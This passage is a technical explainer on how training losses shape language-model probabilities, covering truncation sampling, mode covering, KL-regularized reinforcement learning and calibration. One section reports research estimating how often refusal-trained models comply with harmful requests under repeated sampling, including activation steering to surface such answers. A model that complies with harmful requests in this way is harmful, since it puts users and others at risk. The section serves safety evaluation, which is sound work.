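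It is less clear whether the bottleneck limits real models. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares models with the next-token frequencies in their training data, and calculates how closely an output layer of the same width could match those frequencies if the rest of the network imposed no limits. The best possible match was far closer than even the largest trained models achieved, so something other than the bottleneck was limiting them, at least on the contexts tested. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) adds that the bottleneck need not affect which token is most probable, and argues that it also hampers training.

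Distributions spread over many tokens seem harder to learn in several ways. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) analysed an output layer trained with cross-entropy on contexts in which k tokens are equally likely. Storing such a distribution takes about k times as much capacity as storing a single certain answer, and representing every such distribution requires a hidden vector of length at least proportional to k. Early in training, the KL divergence falls at a rate proportional to 1/k. Training on single observed tokens also adds noise unless k is 1. They found the same pattern in language models trained on real text.

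This result may be compatible with LeBrun and colleagues' finding that their models did better on artificial languages with more varied continuations, although the two seem to conflict. They compared sequences of equal total probability, and a sequence from a more predictable language needs more tokens to reach the same probability, so errors can add up over more tokens.

### Why decoders cut off the tail

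Most programs that generate text set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero and rescale the rest before sampling. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level, such as 0.95.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, treat a model's forecast as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. They attribute the uniform part to log loss. A model can't identify exactly which tokens are impossible, and log loss is very large when a token given almost no probability occurs, so the model learns to leave a little probability on every token. This adds little to the loss on human text. When the model generates text, though, one bad token becomes part of the context for all the later ones. The paper demonstrates this with a 5-gram model, which predicts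 each word from the previous four. After a uniform distribution was mixed in, the model's text became nonsense as soon as it sampled a word that had never followed those four.

Finlayson and colleagues give a guarantee for such cut-offs. If the model's forecast for every token is at least e^(−δ) times the true probability, the forecasts for all tokens other than i sum to at least e^(−δ)(1 − qᵢ), where qᵢ is the true probability of token i. A token with a true probability of zero can therefore receive at most 1 − e^(−δ), so cutting every token at or below that level removes all the impossible ones. For example, if no forecast is more than 1% too low, the cut-off is 0.01. However, a low average log loss doesn't guarantee any such limit for every token, and the cut also removes real words that are rare.

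Choosing where to cut is therefore a compromise. After "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every other name. Hewitt and colleagues instead cut a token only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and one that depends on the entropy of the forecast. People judged the resulting long documents more plausible. But the near-uniform mixture is only a simplification. Finlayson and colleagues show cases in which GPT-2 XL ranks an implausible token above a plausible one, so no threshold can remove the implausible token and keep the plausible one.

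Truncation is still used with newer models. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) treats the far tail as noise and proposes another cut-off, because raising the temperature lets more bad tokens past the existing cut-offs. According to Cao and colleagues, truncation lowers entropy but raises log loss on human text. Strictly, the log loss becomes infinite if the text contains even one token that the decoder has cut.

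### Estimating how often a model will do something rare

If a model answers a million questions a day, a one-in-a-million failure will happen about once a day. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but with 74.0% at least once when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

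One method reduces the sampling needed by altering the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. It samples from the altered model and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and uses more of its samples on partial answers that seem to be leading to the rare event. It describes the field as still at an early stage.

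These methods estimate the model's own behaviour, so its probabilities don't have to match human text. A model may give a harmful answer far more probability than its training data would justify, but the inflated figure is still the right one for predicting how often the answer will appear. The training rule matters because it helps determine the probabilities the model gives rare continuations. If a continuation never occurs in some context and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, the log regret is 0.0001 and the Brier regret is 0.00000002. Both rules therefore put little pressure on the model to remove the continuation, and the Brier score puts almost none. For harmful answers, later safety training probably matters more than either rule.

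The choice of rule comes up again when researchers grade the estimates. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a given token would be a small model's top choice on random inputs, for tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true values by running each model on more than four billion inputs, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Squared error would have been useless for comparing the methods, since even an estimate of zero is never wrong by more than 0.00001. They used the Itakura–Saito loss instead, a proper rule that depends only on the true probability divided by the estimate:

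ratio − log(ratio) − 1

An estimate 100 times too low has a loss of 94.4, and one 100 times too high has a loss of 3.6. For a rare event, log regret is 3.6 times the true probability when the estimate is 100 times too low, and 94.4 times the true probability when it is 100 times too high.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe a family of proper scoring rules whose regret is the integral of (t − q) × t^(−α) from the true probability q to the estimate. Setting α = 0 gives squared error, up to a constant factor, α = 1 corresponds to log regret for a rare event, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. When α is below 1.5, an overestimate by a given factor gets a larger penalty than an underestimate by the same factor. When α is above 1.5, it gets a smaller one. They also add a small constant to t so that an estimate of zero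 gets a large penalty instead of an infinite one.

The ranking of real estimators depended on α. With α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's own method did best on two of Wu and Hilton's three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. That tendency may suit someone checking for catastrophic failures but not someone who has to investigate every alarm. The models had at most four layers, so the results are weak evidence of how well either method would work on a large model.

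Forecasting can extend such estimates to more queries than anyone has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of a few hundred queries was to produce a harmful output, then used the ten highest values to predict the highest among tens of thousands of queries. In most of their tests, they read the probability of a specified harmful text directly from the model's forecasts. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse tests. They report both absolute error and error in the logarithm, because mistakes about small probabilities barely affect absolute error. Across all their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all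 the queries.

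## Whether log loss makes models cover everything

Researchers often describe log loss as mode covering. A mode is a region where a distribution puts much of its probability, such as one of several common ways to continue a story. A mode-covering model gives some probability to everything in the data, even if it also gives some to text that would never occur there. Critics blame covering for incoherent text, while defenders say it lets the model still produce unusual but correct answers.

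### Forward and reverse KL

The idea comes from comparing the two directions of the KL divergence. The regret under log loss is the forward KL divergence, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). Reverse KL swaps the forecast p and the truth q:

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Forward KL averages over the outcomes that really occur. It grows without limit as the model's probability for a possible outcome approaches zero, but it penalizes wasted probability only mildly. A model that puts 1% of its probability on impossible outcomes and divides the rest correctly has a forward KL of about 0.01. Its reverse KL is infinite, because reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, some of which are impossible. If instead two outcomes are equally likely and the model predicts only one of them, forward KL is infinite and reverse KL is 0.69.

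This is why textbooks call forward KL mode covering and reverse KL mode seeking. Their standard illustration fits a single bell curve to data with two separate humps. Minimizing forward KL gives a wide curve that covers both humps and the empty space between them, whereas minimizing reverse KL typically gives a narrow curve over one hump. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact example. Suppose the data come from several groups that don't overlap, and the model can reproduce only one of them. If that group makes up a share π of the data, the model's reverse KL is −log π, which is lowest for the largest group. With shares of 70% and 30%, reverse KL is 0.36 for the larger group and 1.20 for the smaller one, while forward KL is infinite for both.

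Both divergences are zero when the model matches the truth, so the labels apply only to misspecified models or models that have not finished learning. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the errors also have to be fairly large for the labels to apply. When a forecast is close to the truth, reverse KL has the same small-error approximation as log regret, so training with either direction of KL changes the network in nearly the same way. Log loss and the Brier score, by contrast, differ even for small errors.

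Reverse KL isn't the regret of any scoring rule, and computing it requires the true probabilities, which text doesn't supply. Developers can use it in distillation, where a teacher model supplies the probabilities that a student model learns to match.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that forward KL lets a model write new text because the model has to keep some probability on every text in the corpus, which keeps a broad range of possibilities open. But the forward KL from the corpus itself is lowest for a model that has memorized the corpus and gives no probability to anything else. The direction of the divergence therefore doesn't explain the ability to write new text, which must come from the way a network generalizes.

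### A choice between too narrow and too broad

Suppose one token has a true probability of 0.9, 100 others have 0.001 each, and a network can produce only two forecasts. The narrow forecast gives the main token 0.9999 and the broad one gives it 0.6. Both divide the remaining probability evenly among the other 100.

| Measure | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Log regret (forward KL), in nats | 0.596 | 0.226 |
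| Reverse KL, in nats | 0.105 | 0.311 |
| Brier regret | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| Spherical regret | 0.00006 | 0.0014 |

Log loss ranks the broad forecast above the narrow one, and the other three measures do the reverse. Sampling from the broad forecast produces a token other than the main one 40% of the time, compared with 10% under the true distribution. Over ten such positions, sampling from the true distribution produces the main token all ten times in 35% of cases. The broad forecast does so in 0.6% of cases and the narrow one in 99.9%.

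Log loss doesn't always favour the broader forecast. If the narrow forecast gave the main token a probability of 0.99, its log regret would be 0.144 and it would beat the broad forecast under every measure in the table. The narrow forecast in the example does badly under log loss because the probabilities it gives the rare tokens are 1,000 times too low.

All the tokens in this example are valid, so the broad model's only error is producing the rare ones too often. Covering does more harm when the extra probability goes to invalid tokens, some of which may begin false statements. If the network can't distinguish the 100 valid rare tokens from 100 invalid ones and has to give all 200 the same probability, the best forecast is 0.9 for the main token and 0.0005 for each of the others, so 5% of samples are invalid. This forecast is best under log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score,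 so switching between these rules would not help while the network can't distinguish the valid tokens from the invalid ones.

### Log loss and the spread of the forecast

Zucchet and Linderman prove more generally that, at an optimum of log loss, a model's average entropy is higher than that of the true distribution by exactly the remaining regret. A model that can't match the data therefore ends up too uncertain on average.

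The proof takes a few lines. Multiplying the weights of the last layer by a number slightly above 1 multiplies every logit by that number. At an optimum, this can't change the loss to first order. The slope of the expected log loss in each logit zₖ is pₖ − qₖ, so, averaged over contexts,

Σ pₖzₖ = Σ qₖzₖ

Within one context, log pₖ is zₖ minus a number that is the same for every token, so we can replace zₖ with −log pₖ on both sides and the equation still holds. The left side becomes the model's entropy, and the right side becomes its log loss, which is the entropy of the truth plus the regret.

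Zucchet and Linderman checked this on two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. On pretraining text, the models' entropy closely matched their log loss, even though developers often stop pretraining before the loss has fully settled. After OLMo 2 was trained further on example answers, its entropy matched its log loss on those answers but no longer on the pretraining text.

They conclude that pretrained models assign probability outside the range of the data instead of being overconfident. The equality alone doesn't establish this, because it concerns an average and doesn't show where the extra probability goes. In the 101-token example, the broad forecast has far too much entropy, yet it puts all its probability on valid tokens. An average can also hide contexts in which the model is too certain.

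The same argument doesn't link entropy to the Brier loss, because the Brier slope has an extra factor of pₖ. A model trained with the Brier loss therefore isn't guaranteed to be too spread out.

### Two attempts to cover less

In 2023, two groups of researchers proposed new losses because they thought covering harmed generated text. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* that log loss makes a model cover every training text, however bad, and so give corrupted text too much probability. They proposed instead to minimize total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast and true probabilities. In the 101-token example, this distance is 0.10 for the narrow forecast and 0.30 for the broad one.

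This distance is zero only at the truth, but it also requires the true probabilities. If we substitute a distribution that puts everything on the token that occurred, the distance becomes 1 − pᵢ. That is the improper loss minus p, plus a constant. Ji and colleagues' final loss, TaiLr, lies between minus p and log loss. Its weighting of the log loss has the same effect as training with

−log(γ + (1 − γ)pᵢ) / (1 − γ)

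At γ = 0 this is log loss, and as γ approaches 1 it becomes 1 − pᵢ. In between, the ideal forecast gives unlikely tokens too little probability and the least likely ones none at all. With γ = 0.1, true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02, and the 100 rare tokens in our example would disappear. (In practice Ji and colleagues set a minimum weight, which softens the effect.)

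Like LeBrun and colleagues, they tested the method on an artificial language with known probabilities. The language was the output of a small network trained on image captions, and they trained new networks on 10,000 samples from it. Text sampled from the TaiLr network had a perplexity of 26.9 under the true language, compared with 31.6 for text from the log-loss network. Both networks predicted unseen text about equally well, with perplexities of 22.4 and 22.6, so the TaiLr network produced better samples without losing coverage. When the researchers corrupted texts step by step, the log-loss network overestimated the probability of the corrupted versions more as texts got longer, but the TaiLr network's error stayed nearly constant.

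The gains on real tasks varied. The BLEU score for German-English translation rose from 34.3 to 35.1, and the Mauve score for stories rose from 0.56 to 0.65. The best γ was about 0.1 for translation but about 0.00001 for stories. At the smaller value, TaiLr is almost the same as log loss except for extremely unlikely tokens.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, combine log loss with reverse cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely the model's own text would be under the true distribution. On its own, reverse cross-entropy is lowest for a model that always writes the single most likely text. Because the true distribution is unknown, they use an approximation, and the loss for each token becomes

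−η log pᵢ − (1 − η)pᵢ

This loss is a weighted sum of log loss and minus p, and like TaiLr it is improper. With η = 0.5, true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 lead to an ideal forecast of about 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07. The ideal forecast never gives a possible token zero probability, whereas TaiLr's can.

They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on three kinds of text. The table shows the results for the largest, with 774 million parameters. In each pair, the first number is for log loss and the second for MixCE. A higher Mauve score is better.

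| Text | Perplexity on human text | Mauve, plain sampling | Mauve, tuned top-p sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 18.2 / 23.4 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Web pages | 14.1 / 14.7 | 0.81 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.94 |
| Stories | 22.0 / 21.0 | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.94 |

With plain sampling, people preferred the MixCE model's text to the log loss model's by 135 judgments to 85 on Wikipedia and by 139 to 79 on web pages, with no clear preference on stories. But excluding the least likely tokens during sampling removed most of the difference on Wikipedia, and for the two smaller models it removed nearly all of it on every kind of text. So a developer can often get the benefit of covering less by changing the sampling instead of the loss, and can undo that change later.

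Zhang and colleagues also tried reverse KL alone, on artificial languages in which each word depended only on the one before. Models trained this way gave less probability to impossible word pairs than models trained with forward KL, but they were much further from the true distribution overall. In a language based on web text with a 1,000-word vocabulary, their average distance from the true distribution on a symmetric measure was 0.330, compared with 0.081 for forward KL and 0.075 for a mixture of the two.

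### How small errors grow over a text

Each token a model samples becomes part of the context for the next, so small errors can build up over a long text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this error amplification in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution and the true one. This is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all whole texts, where p and q are the probabilities the two distributions give a text, and it runs from 0 to 2.

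If one of the available models matches the truth, training with log loss finds it given enough data, and the guarantee is no worse for longer texts. If none matches, training with log loss can select a model much worse than the best one available. The ratio between the two models' squared distances from the truth can grow in proportion to the length of the text, or without limit if the models can give probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

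Suppose texts are 1,000 tokens long, each prompt has exactly one correct continuation, and 1% of prompts come from corrupted pages. Model A is perfect on ordinary prompts but gives each correct token on the corrupted pages a probability of only 0.05. Model B is perfect on the corrupted pages but puts 1% of its probability on wrong tokens at each step of ordinary texts. A's average log loss per token is 0.030 and B's is 0.010, so training with log loss selects B. Yet A writes 99% of texts correctly, while B writes an ordinary text correctly only about once in 23,000 attempts. Measured over whole texts, B's squared Hellinger distance is nearly 100 times A's.

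The token-by-token Brier loss also selects B, by an even larger margin (about 0.009 for A against 0.0001 for B). This is consistent with Rohatgi and colleagues' proof that any method based on a sum of token losses can have an error ratio proportional to the length of the text. They also cite an earlier proof that log loss works better than squared error on long texts, even when a correct model is available. Error amplification is therefore a poor reason to replace log loss with a token-level Brier score.

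One method avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities that pairs of models give to whole texts. It replaces the difference between the models' log probabilities with a bounded function of that difference, so no single text can count for too much. This supports the general case for bounded losses, but the method has to search for the model that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large networks. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better than next-token prediction in general, even for a simplified language model. Predicting blocks of K tokens reduces the ratio by a factor of K, but the computation grows very quickly with K, and they prove this only for a vocabulary of two tokens.

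These are worst cases. The proof of the barrier uses separate parameters for each position in the text, and its best available model is already extremely close to the truth. Real networks share parameters across positions, and the theorem doesn't determine how much error they accumulate.

### Entropy that rises with length

Cao and colleagues found a widening gap between a model's entropy on its own text and its log loss on human text, which is a symptom of this build-up. They call a model without the gap "entropy calibrated". The gap widened because entropy rose as the models wrote, while log loss stayed level or fell slightly from the start of a human text to the end.

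Zucchet and Linderman found that entropy matched the log loss when the context came from human text, while Cao and colleagues found that it was too high when the models had written the context themselves. The additional entropy therefore seems to come largely from models conditioning on their own mistakes.

In newer model families, the gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.13 on Wikipedia articles and stories, and to the power −0.35 on code. At a power of −0.1, cutting the gap to a tenth would take a model ten billion times larger.

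Cao and colleagues treat log loss on human text as a measure of coverage, since a model can keep its log loss low only by giving reasonable probability to everything people write. Instruction tuning and lowering the temperature both reduced entropy but raised log loss, so the models became more coherent by covering less of what people write. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy had fallen too far.

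In theory, a model can avoid this trade-off. Cao and colleagues prove that making a token less likely if it tends to lead to unpredictable text can calibrate entropy without raising log loss. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and candidate token, so it can't be run at scale. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) presents a practical version that estimates the entropy of the next few tokens for only a handful of candidates. It multiplies each token's probability by exp(−α × estimated entropy) and rescales the results. In their tests, it did better than standard cut-offs at creative writing, summarization and maths.

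The parameter α is chosen to minimize log loss. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, so the best α can't make the log loss worse. At the best α, the expected entropy of what follows is the same whether the next token comes from the model or from human text. In this case, minimizing log loss corrects the excess entropy once the model has a parameter that allows the correction.

### Why later training needs coverage

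Covering helps when a program can check answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best one. If the right answer in the 101-token example is one of the rare tokens, the chance of producing it at least once in 1,000 samples is 0.1% for the narrow model, 98% for the broad model, and 63% for a model that matched the true distribution. Covering also helps in reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer only if the model produces it.

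In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure this with the coverage profile. At a given N, it is the probability that the model gives an answer drawn from the true distribution at most 1/N of that answer's true probability. Lower values are better. At N = 100, the coverage profile is 10% for the narrow model and zero for the broad one. They prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to do well, provided the training data contain good answers often enough.

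Their main result is that training with log loss improves coverage faster than one would predict from the log loss itself. Suppose a rare answer never appears in the training data and the model gives it zero probability. The forward KL is then infinite, but the coverage profile rises only by the small probability of that answer. The proof relies on the shape of the logarithm. Whenever a model gives a training text less than 1/N of its true probability, its log loss on that text is at least log N higher than the true distribution's. A model that does this often can't have the lowest total loss. With a bounded loss, the penalty would stop growing as N increased, so this argument wouldn't work.

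This is one of the better theoretical reasons to pretrain with log loss, but the theorem assumes that one of the available models matches the truth. Without that assumption, the guarantee can be as weak as the lowest forward KL any available model achieves. Lower log loss also doesn't always mean better coverage during training. When Chen and colleagues trained models on graph problems, the KL divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than KL did.

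### When the labels mislead

Coverage also matters because reinforcement learning may not restore what pretraining left out. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study training that maximizes reward minus β times the reverse KL from a reference model, usually the model before this stage. The ideal result gives answer y a probability proportional to

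π(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where π(y) is its probability under the reference model and R(y) is its reward. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the ratio between their probabilities stays as it was. An answer that started out 1,000 times rarer than another stays 1,000 times rarer, whatever the value of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty doesn't raise the relative probability of the rarer answer either, although many researchers have assumed that it would preserve more variety. They also show that both penalties can lead to distributions with one mode or several, and that the direction matters less than the strength of the penalty, the differences in reward and the reference probabilities. With β = 0.001, a common setting, the optimal solution to the training objective makes one of two initially equally likely answers about 10⁴³ times more likely than the other if its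 reward is 0.1 higher, so training concentrates on that answer.

They also warn against generalizing from the example of a bell curve fitted to a distribution with two humps. A bell curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't match both humps. When they gave the model a separate probability for every outcome, minimizing KL divergence in either direction recovered both humps.

A language model lies between these cases, and experiments suggest that the direction of KL can still matter. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths with reinforcement learning. Reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. When Zucchet and Linderman distilled larger models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether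 the training text came from the teacher or the student. But in a simpler network, reverse KL also left the student with more entropy than the teacher when there were too many contexts to learn or the teacher's forecasts were very spread out.

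## Whether log loss makes models overconfident

A model is overconfident if the probability it gives its top answers is higher than the share of those answers that are right. Researchers have often found networks trained with log loss to be overconfident, first in image recognition and more recently in chatbots. Yet log loss ought to discourage overconfidence more than any bounded rule, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Zucchet and Linderman's result on entropy even implies that a model at an optimum of log loss is less certain, on average, than the true distribution.

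### When no simple adjustment lowers the loss

Every strictly proper loss is lowest at the true probabilities, which are calibrated, but a model that doesn't reach them may not be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Suppose two labels are equally common, and each comes with a number x, spread evenly between −3 and 1 for label 0 and between −1 and 3 for label 1. Between −1 and 1 both labels are equally likely, and outside that range the label is certain. Logistic regression can produce only a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss gives label 1 a probability of about 0.79 when x is 0.9, although the true probability is 0.5.

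Changing every forecast between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5, and all the others to 0 or 1, would make these forecasts exactly right and lower the log loss. This correction doesn't require looking at x again.

Błasiok and colleagues show that this holds in general. A forecaster of yes-or-no events is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on the forecast alone can lower its expected loss. For example, if the event happens on 60% of the occasions when the forecast is 0.7, changing the forecast to 0.6 lowers the loss, but if it happens on 70% of them, no change helps. The argument relies only on strict propriety, so it applies equally to log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score.

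A network can't compute every possible adjustment, so there is also a proof of an approximate version for gradual adjustments, which treat similar forecasts similarly. With squared error, if the best gradual adjustment would lower the loss by 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01 on a measure suited to such adjustments. With log loss, where the adjustments apply to the logits, the same limit holds if the best one would lower the loss by 0.0002 nats.

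Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large networks nearly meet this condition because a few extra layers could carry out such an adjustment, and further training would probably have found one if it were available. This conjecture about training is unproven, but it explains how a network can be far from the true probabilities and still be calibrated. Zucchet and Linderman's equality between entropy and log loss comes from ruling out one such adjustment, multiplying all the logits by the same number.

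### Calibration over meanings

A model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single token, so that token's probability measures its confidence in the answer. Confidence is harder to measure on an open question because the model can word the same answer in several ways. Asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and no single token's probability shows how confident it is in Paris.

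*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those that mean the same thing. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions with 70% confidence, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

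Nobody trains base models to match their confidence in an answer to how often that answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why this might happen anyway, using the example of a model that is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. On those questions, multiplying the probability of every phrasing of the most probable answer by 6/7, and the probability of everything else by 4/3, would lower the confidence to 60%. The log of the reference answer's probability would fall by 0.154 in 60% of cases and rise by 0.288 in the other 40%, so the average log loss would fall by 0.023 nats per answer. A well-trained model should already incorporate such an easy improvement.

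They prove that a model is calibrated over any chosen grouping of answers exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its log loss. In an appendix, they extend the equivalence to other proper losses and show that a model is nearly calibrated when these adjustments can barely lower its loss. Calibration over meanings is therefore not specific to log loss. However, the extension applies the loss to the probabilities of whole answers. This matches ordinary training with log loss, but it matches training with a token-level Brier loss only when answers are one token long.

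### When a network can make the adjustment

A language model has to make the adjustment one token at a time. Suppose again that its confidence in Paris is 70% and should be 60%. A first token of "Paris" or "Rome" settles the answer, so the model should multiply the probability of "Paris" by 6/7 and that of "Rome" by 4/3. If starting with "It's" leaves the chance of answering Paris at 70%, the model should keep the probability of "It's" the same and make the correction at the next token.

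To do this, the network has to compute, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up with each answer, but not which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment needs only a small additional circuit if the network can track its chance of reaching its most likely answer throughout the text. They predict that base models will be calibrated when the models can easily predict their own answers from the question alone.

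Chain-of-thought answers, in which the model reasons step by step before giving its result, often don't meet this condition. If a model could predict its result at the start, it would gain little from working through the problem.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and three answer styles. They added a small set of trainable weights to each model and trained those weights to produce the distribution of the model's final answers directly from the question. Where this worked well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. It worked badly, and calibration was worse, for the chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers.

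### How well calibrated base models are

The main experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families (the paper names Gemini instead of Gemma, but the Google models on its list are Gemma). Two datasets contained maths problems and two contained factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

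The table gives calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition-level maths. An error of zero means perfect calibration, and an error of 0.02 means roughly that confidence and accuracy differ by two percentage points.

| Model | Version | Short answer | Full sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Base | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
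| 8B | Base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14B | Base | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.94 is possible only if a model gives almost the same answer every time and is almost always wrong. This figure may exaggerate how badly these models behave in ordinary use. Some models, especially Qwen models, worked through problems even when told to give only the result, and the researchers excluded those longer responses. That left hard problems that the model had answered without showing any work.

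The base models tend to be underconfident when they use chain-of-thought. If a model reaches the right answer in 30 of 50 attempts and various wrong answers in the rest, its confidence in its most common answer is only 60%, even though that answer is right. If this happens on most questions, the model is underconfident.

These results come from questions with short final answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that it had been an open question whether calibration over meanings holds in long scientific answers, where each step depends on earlier ones. The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

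Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, 2026) searched for adjustments to models' forecasts that would lower the loss on ordinary text. They tested 45 public models from four families (Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi) on web text collected in August 2026. They fitted corrections that used only a model's forecast, not the context, and measured the change in log loss on texts left out of the fitting. A two-parameter correction to the top token's probability lowered the loss by at most 0.044%. More flexible corrections, including a small neural network that could change every token's probability, lowered it by less than 0.34%.

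The expected calibration error was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for the 23 Pythia and Qwen models. This error is the average gap, across 15 groups of predictions sorted by confidence, between the top token's average probability and how often it was right.

Small gains from a simple correction don't prove that the full forecasts are well calibrated, because a better correction might exist. Calibrated forecasts can also be inaccurate. For example, a model that ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated. But if log loss by itself caused overconfidence, these models should have been overconfident, and a simple correction should have removed much of that overconfidence.

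### Training repeatedly on the same labels

Deep image classifiers from the 2010s were also trained with log loss, but in 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that they were badly overconfident. Much smaller networks had been well calibrated in 2005. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between the loss on training examples and the loss on new ones. Developers trained the deep classifiers on small datasets, repeating the same examples many times until the classifiers fitted almost every label.

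Each training label is one-hot, meaning the target is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. Once a network gets every training example right, it can always lower its log loss further by scaling up its logits, because the training data contains no remaining errors that higher confidence would penalize more heavily.

Suppose a network chooses between two labels and classifies every training example and 90% of new examples correctly. For simplicity, suppose also that the logit of its chosen label always exceeds the other label's logit by the same amount.

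| Difference in logits | Confidence | Log loss, training | Log loss, new examples | Brier loss, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 | 0.181 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 0.193 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

The network is calibrated on new examples when the difference is about 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.9. Training pushes the difference past that point, even though the log loss on new examples more than doubles by the last row. Accuracy stays at 90% throughout, so a developer who tracks only accuracy won't notice the problem.

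Pretraining usually avoids this overconfidence because many language models see most of their text only once, so the training loss is close to the loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas classifier developers often keep training as long as accuracy improves.

The problem returns when developers fine-tune a language model on a small set of labelled answers. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Calibration error on held-out questions reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They found the same pattern in two image classifiers. Early in training, one of these classifiers gave low-confidence predictions for many images near class boundaries,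 but almost no low-confidence predictions remained by the end.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that, over ten passes through the data, a measure of how well confidence scores identify bad answers could drop by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next.

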